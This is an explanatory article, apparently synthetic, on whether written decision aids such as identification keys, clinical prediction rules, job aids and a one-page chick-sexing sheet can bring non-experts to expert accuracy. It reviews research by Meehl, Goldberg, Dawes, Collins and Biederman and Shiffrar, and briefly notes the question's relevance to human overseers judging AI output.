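# Can written decision aids lift non-experts to expert accuracy?

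## What a written decision aid is and how its effect is measured

A written decision aid is a text, key, checklist, scoring rule or protocol that sets out which features of a case to check and what to conclude from them. Examples include a birdwatcher's field guide and the card an emergency doctor uses to decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray. People write such aids largely because experts are scarce. An expert can put part of her skill on paper so that someone without her training can attempt the same judgment, and researchers study how well that person does. A non-expert here is anyone without the usual training or practice for the task, such as a villager naming a forest tree or a nurse making a decision that physicians normally make.

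The question has more recently become relevant to the oversight of AI systems. Developers rely on human overseers to judge a model's output so that they can train the model, correct it or approve its use. These overseers now have to judge work in fields they do not know, such as a proof or security code, and an AI model may write the instructions they follow (a proposal called imitative generalisation has models do this deliberately). How far such overseers can be trusted depends partly on how much written guidance helps people who lack the expertise behind it.

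### The main forms

A field guide is a book of illustrations and short descriptions that the user leafs through until a picture matches the plant or animal at hand. An identification key is a fixed series of questions, usually with two possible answers each. The user answers one (do the leaves grow in pairs or singly along the stem?), goes to the question that answer points to, and continues until one name remains. Clinicians use decision rules, in which they check a few findings in the patient and add up points or follow branches to reach an estimate of risk or a recommended action. A checklist is a list of items that the user ticks off so that none is forgotten. A job aid is a sheet or poster of instructions, often pictorial, that a worker keeps in view while doing the task. A protocol guides a health worker through a whole encounter with a patient, from the opening questions to the dose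 of medicine.

The names for written decision aids overlap. Campbell (1996), in *Job performance aids*, treats checklists, flowcharts, decision tables, worksheets and procedural guides as five types of job performance aid, and presents them as an alternative or supplement to training. Harvey, Jennings and colleagues (2008), in *Improving community health worker use of malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Zambia*, define a job aid more narrowly, as verbal or pictorial instructions that improve a health worker's performance in combination with training or supervision. The difference matters because if participants receive both an aid and a course, a study cannot show the effect of the aid alone.

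Decision rules are developed more formally than other decision aids. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule as a combination of three or more predictors, which researchers derive by statistically analysing data from patients with known outcomes. One rule for nausea after surgery gives a weight of 1.27 to being female, 0.78 to taking opioids after the operation, 0.72 to not smoking and 0.65 to a history of such nausea or of motion sickness, then converts the total into a probability. This kind of rule leaves the decision to the clinician, whereas directive rules also name the test or treatment that should follow.

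Leaflets and videos that help patients choose between treatments are also called decision aids, but they serve a different purpose. According to *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*, they are meant to inform people about the options and help them work out what they value. They do not recommend one option over another, so there is no expert answer to score the user against.

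### Three comparisons

A newspaper's claim that a checklist "works as well as a doctor" could be based on any of three comparisons, which support quite different conclusions.

A researcher can compare non-experts who have the aid with non-experts who do not. This shows whether the aid helps. Harvey and colleagues did something close to it in Zambia with volunteer community health workers, few of whom had ever used a rapid malaria test. Workers with only the manufacturer's leaflet carried out 57% of the 16 steps correctly. Another group, with a mostly pictorial job aid, managed 80%, and a group that had the job aid plus three hours of training reached 92%. Those are large differences. But the study had no group of laboratory technicians doing the same tests, so nobody can read off from it how near the volunteers came to expert performance. (The comparison group was not strictly unaided either,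 since the leaflet is itself a written aid, if a poor one.)

Researchers can also compare aided non-experts with experts on the same cases. Only this comparison shows whether aids lift people to expert accuracy, and it is fairly rare. In *Empirical Trials of Plant Field Guides* (Hawthorne, Cable and Marshall, 2014), local residents in Cameroon used picture guides to name species of *Cola* tree without flowers or fruit. They got 46–56% right, depending on the type of picture, while botanists in the United Kingdom got 82–93% of the same species right.

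A third design, common in medicine, compares the rule itself with experts. Researchers apply the rule exactly as written to a set of patients and compare the results with clinicians' own judgments of the same patients. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 31 studies containing 46 such comparisons. In 36 of the comparisons, the rule and the clinicians missed a similar proportion of diagnoses.

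A rule's accuracy in these studies does not show that anyone using it would match the clinicians, because a careful operator applies the rule, often to findings from a clinician's examination. A real user may misread the patient, or misapply, overrule or forget the rule, so Cowley and colleagues treat its accuracy as only its *potential* effect. Trials of the actual effect are much scarcer. Cowley and colleagues cite an evaluation of 434 rules for primary care, only 12 of which had undergone such a trial. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, found 27 randomised studies of diagnosis with and without a rule, and judged most of them at high or uncertain risk of bias on at least half of the points they checked. Even a flawless trial of this kind would show whether a rule improves the care its users give, but if those users were physicians,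 it would not show what a lay person could do with the same rule.

### Reading, combining and carrying out

A cue is a feature of the case that carries information about the answer, such as bone tenderness or the shape of a leaf. Most tasks on which people use aids have three parts: perceiving the cues (reading), drawing a conclusion from them (combining), and performing any physical steps (carrying out). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that machines can take over in much the same way, but splits combining into analysing information and selecting an action.

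Combining cues is the easiest part to write down, since adding 1.27 to 0.72 takes no medical training. Reading them is harder to put on paper because a written description of a cue assumes that the user can recognise it. A rule can specify which stretch of the ankle bone to press, but the user still has to find the place and judge the patient's flinch. Some of that ability may be tacit knowledge, meaning skill that a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words.

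Some designers have built separate aids for separate parts of a judgement. In *Reading and decision aids for improved accuracy and standardization of mammographic diagnosis* (1992), D'Orsi, Getty and colleagues gave radiologists two aids. The "reading aid" was a list of features to look for in a breast X-ray, with a scale for grading each one. The "decision aid" was a computer program that weighted those grades and returned a probability of cancer. To make them, the team interviewed five expert readers about what they looked for, refined the list with perceptual tests, and had experts grade every feature in 150 mammograms so that the weights could come from data. Radiologists still read the X-rays themselves, using the list, and the program did all the combining of grades.

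The Zambian study scored each step of carrying out the test, and the job aid's effect varied so much between steps that a single overall score would have hidden most of the variation. Only 16% of workers with the manufacturer's leaflet wrote the patient's name on the test cassette. With the job aid 76% did, and training made almost no further difference (77%). The share who dropped the used lancet straight into the sharps bin rose from 41% with the leaflet to 62% with the job aid and 96% after training. The share who chose the correct finger, cleaned it and let it dry rose from 26% to 57% to 96%. A plausible explanation is that a picture is enough for a step people did not know about, while handling a sharp object safely takes practice. Harvey and colleagues scored the interpretation of results separately, using photographs of ten finished tests, and the three groups got 54%, 80% and 93%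 right.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

The percentage of correct answers can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If 10 of 100 injured ankles are broken, a person who says none are broken is right 90% of the time but misses every fracture. Two measures, sensitivity and specificity, make this failure visible. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a judge or rule detects, here 0 out of 10. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the judge or rule correctly clears, here 90 out of 90.

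Anyone can raise sensitivity by diagnosing disease more readily, but this lowers specificity because it also produces more false alarms. An aid that only makes its users more cautious has the same effect. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou found two comparisons in which the rule missed fewer diagnoses than the clinicians did, and in both it also labelled more people as having the disease. Better judgment would raise one measure while the other stayed the same. D'Orsi's team reported that, with either sensitivity or specificity held at 0.85, the two aids together raised the other by about 0.05.

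Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If two reviewers each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for passes, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for fails). If they actually agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers are right, because two people who follow the same mistaken guide can agree perfectly.

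### The share of the gap closed

To express how far an aid brings non-experts towards experts, one can divide what they gained by what they could have gained:

share of the gap closed = (aided − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

Suppose non-experts get 60% of cases right without an aid and 80% with it, while experts get 90% right. The aid has closed two thirds of the gap (20 of 30 points), but the aided non-experts still make twice as many errors as the experts, 20 per 100 cases instead of 10. The share of the gap closed helps in judging whether the aid was worth writing. Someone about to act on a thousand of these judgments will care more about the error rate, because aided non-experts would make 100 more mistakes than experts.

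The share also depends on which cases the researcher picked. Suppose that half of the cases in this invented example are easy and half hard:

| Cases | Unaided | Aided | Expert | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half easy, half hard | 60% | 80% | 90% | 67% |
| Easy only | 75% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Hard only | 45% | 65% | 85% | 50% |
| Four fifths easy | 69% | 89% | 93% | 83% |

The people and the aid are the same in every row, and the aid always adds 20 points. A researcher who happened to choose easy cases could still report that the aid raised non-experts to expert accuracy.

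Real studies show the same sensitivity to the choice of cases. D'Orsi and colleagues reported that the mammography aids added about 0.05 overall but about 0.15 on a subset of more difficult images. Swets, Getty and Pickett (1991) warned that case difficulty can affect two diagnostic methods to different degrees and so distort the comparison between them. Hawthorne and colleagues recorded 85% accuracy for plant-guide users in Ghana and 74–82% in Grenada, far above the Cameroonian figures, but the plants and people were different, and their summary of results gives no expert score for either country. They give only a general figure, below 22%, for what residents knew without a guide. If the Cameroonian figure was also below 22%, the guides there closed roughly a third to two thirds of the gap between residents and botanists.

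The expert benchmark can move the result just as much. In the invented example, the aid closes two thirds of the gap if experts score 90%, but 80% of it if they score 85% and 57% if they score 95%. Sometimes there is hardly any gap. *Species identification by experts and non-experts* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2016) asked people whether pairs of bumblebee illustrations from two field guides showed the same species. The seven experts, who could name about 21 British species each, scored 56%. The 40 novices, who could name fewer than one on average, scored between 54% and 57%. When the gap is that close to zero, the share closed is meaningless, and a gain of two points could look like a very large effect.

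That result is partly due to the scoring. The experts answered "don't know" on 11% of trials, which counted as not correct, and they were right on about 63% of the pairs they did answer. With only seven experts, little can be concluded from the difference. The task was also unusual for them because it left out the insect's behaviour, its season and the keys they would normally consult. In *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs*, Colgan, Hatfield and colleagues (2024) gave an expert four to six photographs of each bee. Where both the photographs and the captured specimen yielded a name, the two names matched for 95% of 486 bees. Bumblebee experts' results therefore range from near chance to nearly always consistent, depending on the material they are given.

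Measuring accuracy also requires deciding which answers are right, and often an expert decides. Studies of amateur naturalists usually score them against an expert's identification, which makes the expert's accuracy 100% by definition. Colgan and colleagues tested that assumption by sending another expert 23 of the 24 bees whose identifications from photograph and specimen had differed. This expert agreed with the original specimen label for 11 bees and with the photograph identification for 10, and named a third species for the other two. A non-expert scored against any one of these experts would have had some correct answers marked wrong.

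## Why written rules might match experts and why they might not

Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the middle of the twentieth century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. If a formula can match an expert, written instructions might bring a non-expert close to expert accuracy. But philosophers and sociologists of science have described capable people who followed instructions closely and still failed, because the experts knew something that nobody had written down. Both groups have good evidence, but they have mostly studied different parts of an expert's work.

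### Formulas against clinicians

Clinics and universities often use information such as test scores and interview ratings to predict how a person will turn out. A professional can weigh the information in her head (clinical prediction), or a clerk can put it through a fixed formula (statistical prediction). In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared the two, and the formula nearly always did at least as well as the professional.

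About ten years later, Meehl could point to only one study in which clinicians had beaten a formula, and another psychologist promptly disputed it, according to Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes himself had found no study in which clinicians beat a formula that used the same coded information. Later results were more mixed. A meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) found that formulas did better on average, but it also found many ties and a few studies in which clinicians did clearly better. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou found that ties are common in medicine too.

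A tie between the rule and the expert supports giving the rule to a non-expert, because the clerk in Meehl's comparison needs no training in psychology. The philosophers Bishop and Trout suggest that some experts should decide their cases with a formula that a bright eight-year-old could work out, and accept the child's answer. They concede that discovering the formula takes some expertise.

### Copies that beat the original

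Formulas of this kind normally come from records of how past cases turned out. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether one could build a formula from an expert's judgments alone.

Goldberg used the answers of 861 psychiatric patients to a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, which yields 11 scores per patient. Hospitals had already diagnosed each patient as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used the scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. The calculation did not use the diagnoses, so each formula only imitated one psychologist. Yet when Goldberg compared both with the diagnoses, 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When he built the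 formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted clinician will rate the same set of scores differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. He expressed the argument in an equation, with accuracy measured as a correlation (1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none):

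accuracy of the judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

accuracy of the formula that imitates the judge = G × Re

Re measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the diagnosis. G measures how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with that best one. Rs measures how closely her ratings follow her weighted sum, and C reflects any skill at spotting patterns that a weighted sum cannot capture.

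For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Re was 0.46, so her formula scored 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Her inconsistency (Rs = 0.77) reduced this to 0.24. She also noticed patterns that the formula missed, which added back about 0.05, for a final score of 0.28 (the figures are averages, so they don't add up exactly). She lost more through inconsistency than she gained from noticing those patterns.

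The gain from 0.28 to 0.31 is small. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored higher, at 0.35, and a formula built to imitate that average did no better (0.33). This fits Goldberg's explanation, since averaging also removes random error. A formula from Goldberg's earlier work, which anyone who can add and subtract could use, adds three of the scores and subtracts two others. It reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best single psychologist. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried this formula and dropped it on the grounds that it made obvious errors, although as far as he and Goldberg knew, no clinician had ever done better.

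### Three cues and equal weights

Dawes went on to argue that the exact weights hardly matter. Take a psychology department that has to choose between two applicants, using a test score, an average college grade and a rating of how selective the applicant's college was. These numbers are on different scales, so one first subtracts the average from each and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Then one adds up the results. In this invented example the averages are 650, 3.5 and 3, and the standard deviations are 50, 0.2 and 1:

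| Cue | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 750, which becomes +2.0 | 680, which becomes +0.6 |
| College grades | 3.3, which becomes −1.0 | 3.7, which becomes +1.0 |
| College selectivity | 3, which becomes 0.0 | 4, which becomes +1.0 |
| Total | +1.0 | +2.6 |

Applicant B wins, and she would still win, by 3.2 to 3.0, if the department counted the test score double. Different weights tend to put people in a similar order as long as every cue counts in the right direction. Dawes notes that even when two cues are uncorrelated, a total that doubles the first and a total that doubles the second correlate at 0.80.

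Dawes had real data on the same three cues from students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated some years after admission. The equally weighted total correlated 0.48 with those ratings. The admissions committee's own judgments correlated 0.19, but that figure covers only 23 of the 111 students because the committee's rating scale had changed.

With his colleague Corrigan, Dawes also tried weights drawn at random, 10,000 sets for each task, keeping only the direction of each cue. His results for four comparisons, again as correlations with the true outcome, were:

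| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past outcomes, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

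Random weights did about as well as weights copied from the judges, or better. So the accuracy of the copies in Goldberg's study probably depended little on the exact weights the psychologists gave the scores. Knowing which scores to use and whether each should raise or lower the prediction was nearly enough. The judges in the two rows on grades were graduate students, so those rows are weaker evidence about experts.

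Fitted weights did worse than equal ones when data were scarce, because fitting to a few cases picks up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes says fitting needs 15 or 20 cases per cue. The sample of 861 patients was large enough, and fitted weights did much better there. Someone writing a decision aid without much data can therefore weight the cues equally and lose little accuracy, but fitting the weights is better when good data exist.

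Sometimes a single cue predicts as well as experts do. In one study, 43 bank loan officers used financial ratios to judge which half of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better.

### Who read the cues

In all these studies, the judge and the formula used cues that were already written down as numbers. Someone had designed the questionnaire, decided that college selectivity was worth recording, or drawn up the firm's accounts. The formulas were used only to combine the cues, after people, often with training, had chosen and recorded them.

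Dawes thought experts were good at choosing and coding information but poor at combining it, and he described a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, that separates the two abilities. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, graded several features in each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. The graded features did predict survival when a statistical formula combined them, so the doctors had identified useful information but combined it poorly.

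A non-expert couldn't have used that formula without the doctors, because she couldn't have graded the biopsies herself. But anyone who can find two figures in a set of accounts can apply the bankruptcy rule. Formulas match experts in both cases, but we can learn much about what a written aid could do for a non-expert only from the bankruptcy case.

The comparison also favours the formula, because Dawes's claim concerned judges and formulas with the same coded information. A clinician who meets the patient may notice something that nobody thought to code, but most of these studies give her no chance to use it. Dawes himself brings up chess, where grandmasters consider no more moves than weaker players do but know which ones to consider. If an expert's advantage lies in noticing what matters, a study that gives everyone the same list of numbers will tend to miss it.

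### Knowledge that experts cannot tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi claimed that we know more than we can tell. For instance, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. He called such knowledge tacit.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's five-stage account of how novices become experts leads to a similar conclusion. A novice driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience she relies on such rules less, until as an expert she sees what the situation calls for and does it. If the Dreyfuses are right, an expert who writes down rules is describing how beginners behave, and someone who follows those rules faithfully will become only a good beginner. Goldberg's results count against this view, at least for diagnosis from test scores, where the psychologists' rules did better than the psychologists.

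The British sociologist Harry Collins thinks the word "tacit" covers several different things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that the other person needs to be told.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science could in principle describe it, though a description may not help anyone to ride.
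- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living among others who have it. Knowing how to ride in traffic is partly of this sort. So is a master baker's sense of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

Collins sees no way at present to write down collective tacit knowledge. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, questions whether it exists, arguing that the evidence shows only that people learn from interacting with one another, which doesn't require any knowledge that belongs to the group as a whole. The dispute may not matter much to someone writing an aid, since on either view the reader has to have spent time among the right people.

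### The laser that nobody could build from the page

Collins began by following physicists' attempts to build a transversely excited atmospheric-pressure (TEA) laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974), which produces an infrared beam from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. The laser needs an even electrical discharge, but at that pressure electricity tends to jump through the gas in a single arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had one working in 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

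In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them and later at five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. Plenty of written material existed by then, and several of the people he spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, but none had got one to work, even with unpublished reports.

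Apart from Origin, every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser. They visited, telephoned, or exchanged staff, and often their first attempt after a visit failed and they had to go back. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the device, and both failed. Another group made what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

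Fifty years later, in a *Physics Today* Q&A (2021), Collins explained one thing that had gone wrong. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to the top electrode. The capacitor was large and heavy, so a physicist working from the diagram would stand it on the bench. This made the lead to the electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) kept the laser from firing. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one too.

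The experts could also be wrong about what mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to achieve this precision found the job impossible, and Collins estimates that talking to its neighbours could have saved it perhaps six months and £2,000. Two other laboratories had lasers that worked perfectly well with cruder electrodes. One, also British, had filed them roughly to shape with templates, and the other, in America, had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

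The study does not prove that skill cannot be passed on in writing, though people often cite it as proof. The texts were poor, partly on purpose. Collins judged that the early articles were meant to establish who had been first and did little else, and a member of Origin told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". In 2021, however, he said that the journals had contained very good information. Physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A much fuller article appeared later, with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to follow it. The laboratory began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins's paper appeared before anyone knew whether the attempt had worked.

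But the people who failed were trained physicists in equipped laboratories. A lay person with the same articles would surely have done worse.

### Not yet written or impossible to write

The length of a lead is easy to write down once somebody knows that it matters. Collins came to the same view in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, where he classes a lot of what the TEA-laser builders had to learn as relational, meaning that people can put it into words a bit at a time.

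Collins's earlier paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), left open whether tacit knowledge can be written down. It defines tacit knowledge as things people can pass on through personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, diagrams or instructions. If the knowledge just hasn't been written down yet, an aid's writer can watch users fail, find the missing step and add it. Revising the aid won't help much if the knowledge can't be written down at all.

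Collins's 2001 paper is about measuring how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing once it is set vibrating. A Moscow group had reported extremely long times for about 20 years, and no Western laboratory could match them. Physicists in Glasgow visited Moscow for a week and then had a Moscow colleague work beside them, but still fell short. They succeeded in June 1999, when he came back for another week. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. By then the skill had clearly passed from one person to another, though it is hard to tell whether a longer manual would have passed it on sooner. Collins thought that including a little more information in experimental reports would help others repeat such work. He also expected some unrecognised knowledge to become explicit as the science advanced.

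Goldberg's method recovers a usable rule from a person's judgments without asking her to explain them, so a rule may exist even when an expert cannot state it. Dawes traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, proposed using such formulas to work out what was in the mind of a judge of corn. The formula only has to give answers as good as the expert's, even if it doesn't describe how she thinks. Researchers have also tried to write down a rule for chick sexing, a standard example of a skill that experts cannot explain.

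The method can only find rules based on cues that someone has already listed and measured. If the expert is responding to something else, the analysis will miss it. An expert may therefore be following a rule even when the method fails to find one, and may know things that a successful formula leaves out.

Even when experts can describe their methods, their descriptions may also be wrong. Clinicians who used the MMPI believed that telling psychosis from neurosis depended on intricate patterns among the scores, but research found that simply adding scores was more accurate than their judgments. A guide based on interviews with them might have listed pages of patterns to look for, much as the laser builders told others to use precise parts when less precise banister rail worked.

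### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for his work on errors of intuition. His fellow psychologist Gary Klein was known, according to McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, for work on how intuition helps people in high-pressure settings such as firefighting and intensive care. They spent some years trying to work out where they disagreed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict what happens, and the person has to have had a real opportunity to learn those regularities through long practice with quick and clear feedback. An expert's confidence in a judgment is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted.

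They call the first condition validity. The online text *Expertise* illustrates it by contrasting the stock market, where prices should already reflect whatever the public knows, with chess and poker. Poker involves a good deal of luck but is still a valid environment, because a player with good judgment wins more often over many hands and can learn from them.

These conditions help explain why the two bodies of research look so different. An admissions committee learns little from its mistakes, because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have done and waits years to see how the accepted ones do. A simple rule can beat such a committee without being very good. Dawes's equally weighted total had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings, which means it accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in them. A non-expert using that rule would reach "expert accuracy"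 mainly because the experts were not very accurate. By contrast, a physicist with a TEA laser finds out at once whether it works, and the people who had mastered it could do something that others could not.

When an environment is regular enough for experts to learn a skill, researchers can also find reliable cues in it. If those cues are easy to describe, a written rule may do very well there too.

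### Which tasks an aid should help with

If Dawes and Goldberg are right, a written aid should work best where the cues are easy to observe but hard to combine. There it should make non-experts as accurate as experts, and sometimes more accurate, because it also removes the inconsistency that lowers experts' accuracy. The aid could be short and its weights rough. Experts who followed it strictly should improve too, but they would probably lose some of the benefit if they overruled it whenever it felt wrong.

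Collins's work suggests a more uneven pattern. Aids should fail where the user has to perceive something that words and pictures don't convey, where the task requires manual skill gained through practice, or where people learn what counts as a good result from colleagues. Where the missing knowledge is only relational, a first draft may fail badly, but a later one may succeed if its author has watched people use the earlier one.

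Both sides would predict that non-experts can succeed with the bankruptcy ratio and that a lay person would fail at grading biopsies. They disagree about tasks in which the cues can be named but may be hard to see, such as the shape of a leaf or tenderness over a particular bone. A fair test would have non-experts use the same rule twice, once with an expert's readings of the cues and once with their own. If they match the experts when using the expert's readings but fall well short when using their own, the rule was sound and they had trouble reading the cues.

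## Laboratory experiments with short written instructions

Chick sexing is a hard test for written rules because the people who do it well often cannot explain how they do it. Egg producers want hens, but a cockerel's comb takes about a month to appear, so hatcheries pay specialists to separate the sexes on the first day. The specialist squeezes the chick to expose a bead of tissue the size of a pinhead and looks at it for about half a second. Professionals sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% of them right.

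### One sheet for sexing chicks

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to describe the visual part of this skill on a single sheet. They started with Heimer Carlson of Petaluma, California, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They watched him sort several hundred birds, then gave him 18 printed pictures of chick genitals and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each. Biederman had studied these pictures on and off for almost twenty years without finding any difference between the males and the females. Using Carlson's circles, the two psychologists found that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

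A reader of their sheet finds two large lobes near the bottom of the picture, then looks at the swelling between the ends of the lobes or just above them. A male's swelling is round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's is either flattish or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. The sheet had two example drawings for each sex and took about a minute to read.

The novices were 36 students and faculty members at two universities, none of whom knew anything about chick sexing. They all sorted the 18 pictures, knowing that half were male. The group at Santa Cruz then read the sheet and sorted the pictures again in a new order, while the group at Buffalo sorted them again without reading it. Nobody learned their score between the two rounds. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, sorted the same pictures.

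| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals, without the sheet | 72% | – |

Seeing the pictures a second time clearly didn't help by itself. Biederman and Shiffrar assigned participants to groups by university instead of at random, which is a weakness. But the groups started at the same level, and it is hard to think of a difference between two universities that would produce a 30-point gap within minutes.

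The psychologists also checked whether novices and professionals found the same pictures difficult. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures was 0.21 before the novices read the sheet and 0.82 afterwards. The novices had started to make the professionals' mistakes as well as their correct choices, so both groups were probably using much the same cue.

Biederman and Shiffrar think the sheet worked because its cue was easy to see. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, and people easily tell bulging from hollow, but they are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature. They expected one-line rules to work for other objects that differ in this way, and offered one for telling Warsaw Pact tanks from NATO tanks by the curve at the back of the turret, but they didn't test it.

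### Why the novices beat the professionals

On these pictures, the share of the gap closed is

(84 − 60.5) / (72 − 60.5) = 2.04, or 204%.

The professionals' score of 72% on this test is too low a benchmark for expert accuracy. Measured against it, one minute of reading improved the novices' accuracy by twice the amount they needed to match people who had done the job for decades. Novices could in principle close more than 100% of the gap, since some of the formulas in Goldberg's and Dawes's work did beat the experts, but the professionals' own records make that very unlikely here. Hatcheries paid them by the bird and kept careful count, and their best accuracy averaged 99.4%, so a test on which they score 72% does not measure their skill at work.

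Much of the professionals' shortfall comes from the choice of pictures. The poultry scientist who published them in the early 1940s wanted to show rare and difficult types. Two of the nine males pictured, for instance, belong to types that together make up 0.58% of male chicks. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type was, the professionals' expected score rose to 84.1%, compared with 89.8% for novices with the sheet and 65.3% for novices without it. The share of the gap closed falls to 130%, which is still implausibly high.

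Biederman and Shiffrar guess that the rest of the professionals' shortfall came from working with still images. A sexer who is unsure about a live chick can vary the pressure of her fingers and watch the bead change shape, which is impossible with a photograph. Some of these photographs also made a hollow bead look like a bulging one, and all five professionals called one such female a male. None of the sexers had seen pictures of chick genitals before, and most had doubts about judging from them.

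The novices' score may be too high. The psychologists looked for a feature that separated the males from the females in these 18 pictures, then tested it on the same pictures because they knew of no others. A rule found this way usually does worse on new cases.

The sheet also explains only how to read the cue. A sexer must also hold the chick, empty its gut and open the vent without injuring it, and the experiment tested none of these skills. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could immediately match professionals on the job.

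Even the weighted 89.8% would be a poor result in a hatchery. In the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right 97.2% of the time to break even. Someone who was right 89.8% of the time would have owed the hatchery about $2.67 for every hundred birds.

### What the years of practice add

The professionals, who sorted about a million birds a year, estimated that they had reached 95% accuracy after two or three months but had taken two to six years to reach their peak. Several said they had spent the extra years learning rare types. One put the number of types at 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. None remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live birds and having an expert check their work. A sheet like Biederman and Shiffrar's might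 have saved them some of the first few months. For the later years, the two psychologists suggested an album of rare types, so that learners would not have to wait for each one to turn up.

In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) proposes how instruction and practice fit together. Expert sexers often say that they just see the answer. One recalled a colleague saying of a difficult bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Horsey argues that such experts are still responding to individual features without being aware of it. His best evidence comes from reading. Skilled readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance, yet people asked whether certain words named a flower often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing.

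Horsey argues that people learn a cue unconsciously only if they see it many times while attending to the right place. Farmers had seen chicks for thousands of years, but nobody discovered the difference between the sexes until the 1920s because nothing drew their attention to the bead. Written instructions can direct attention within a minute, but the repetitions still take time. Until she has had them, the learner will use the cue consciously and, presumably, slowly. Horsey based this view on comparisons between chick sexing and other skills, and ran no experiment on sexers. If he is right, a written aid can spare learners the search for the cue but not most of the practice.

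### One cue for detecting lies

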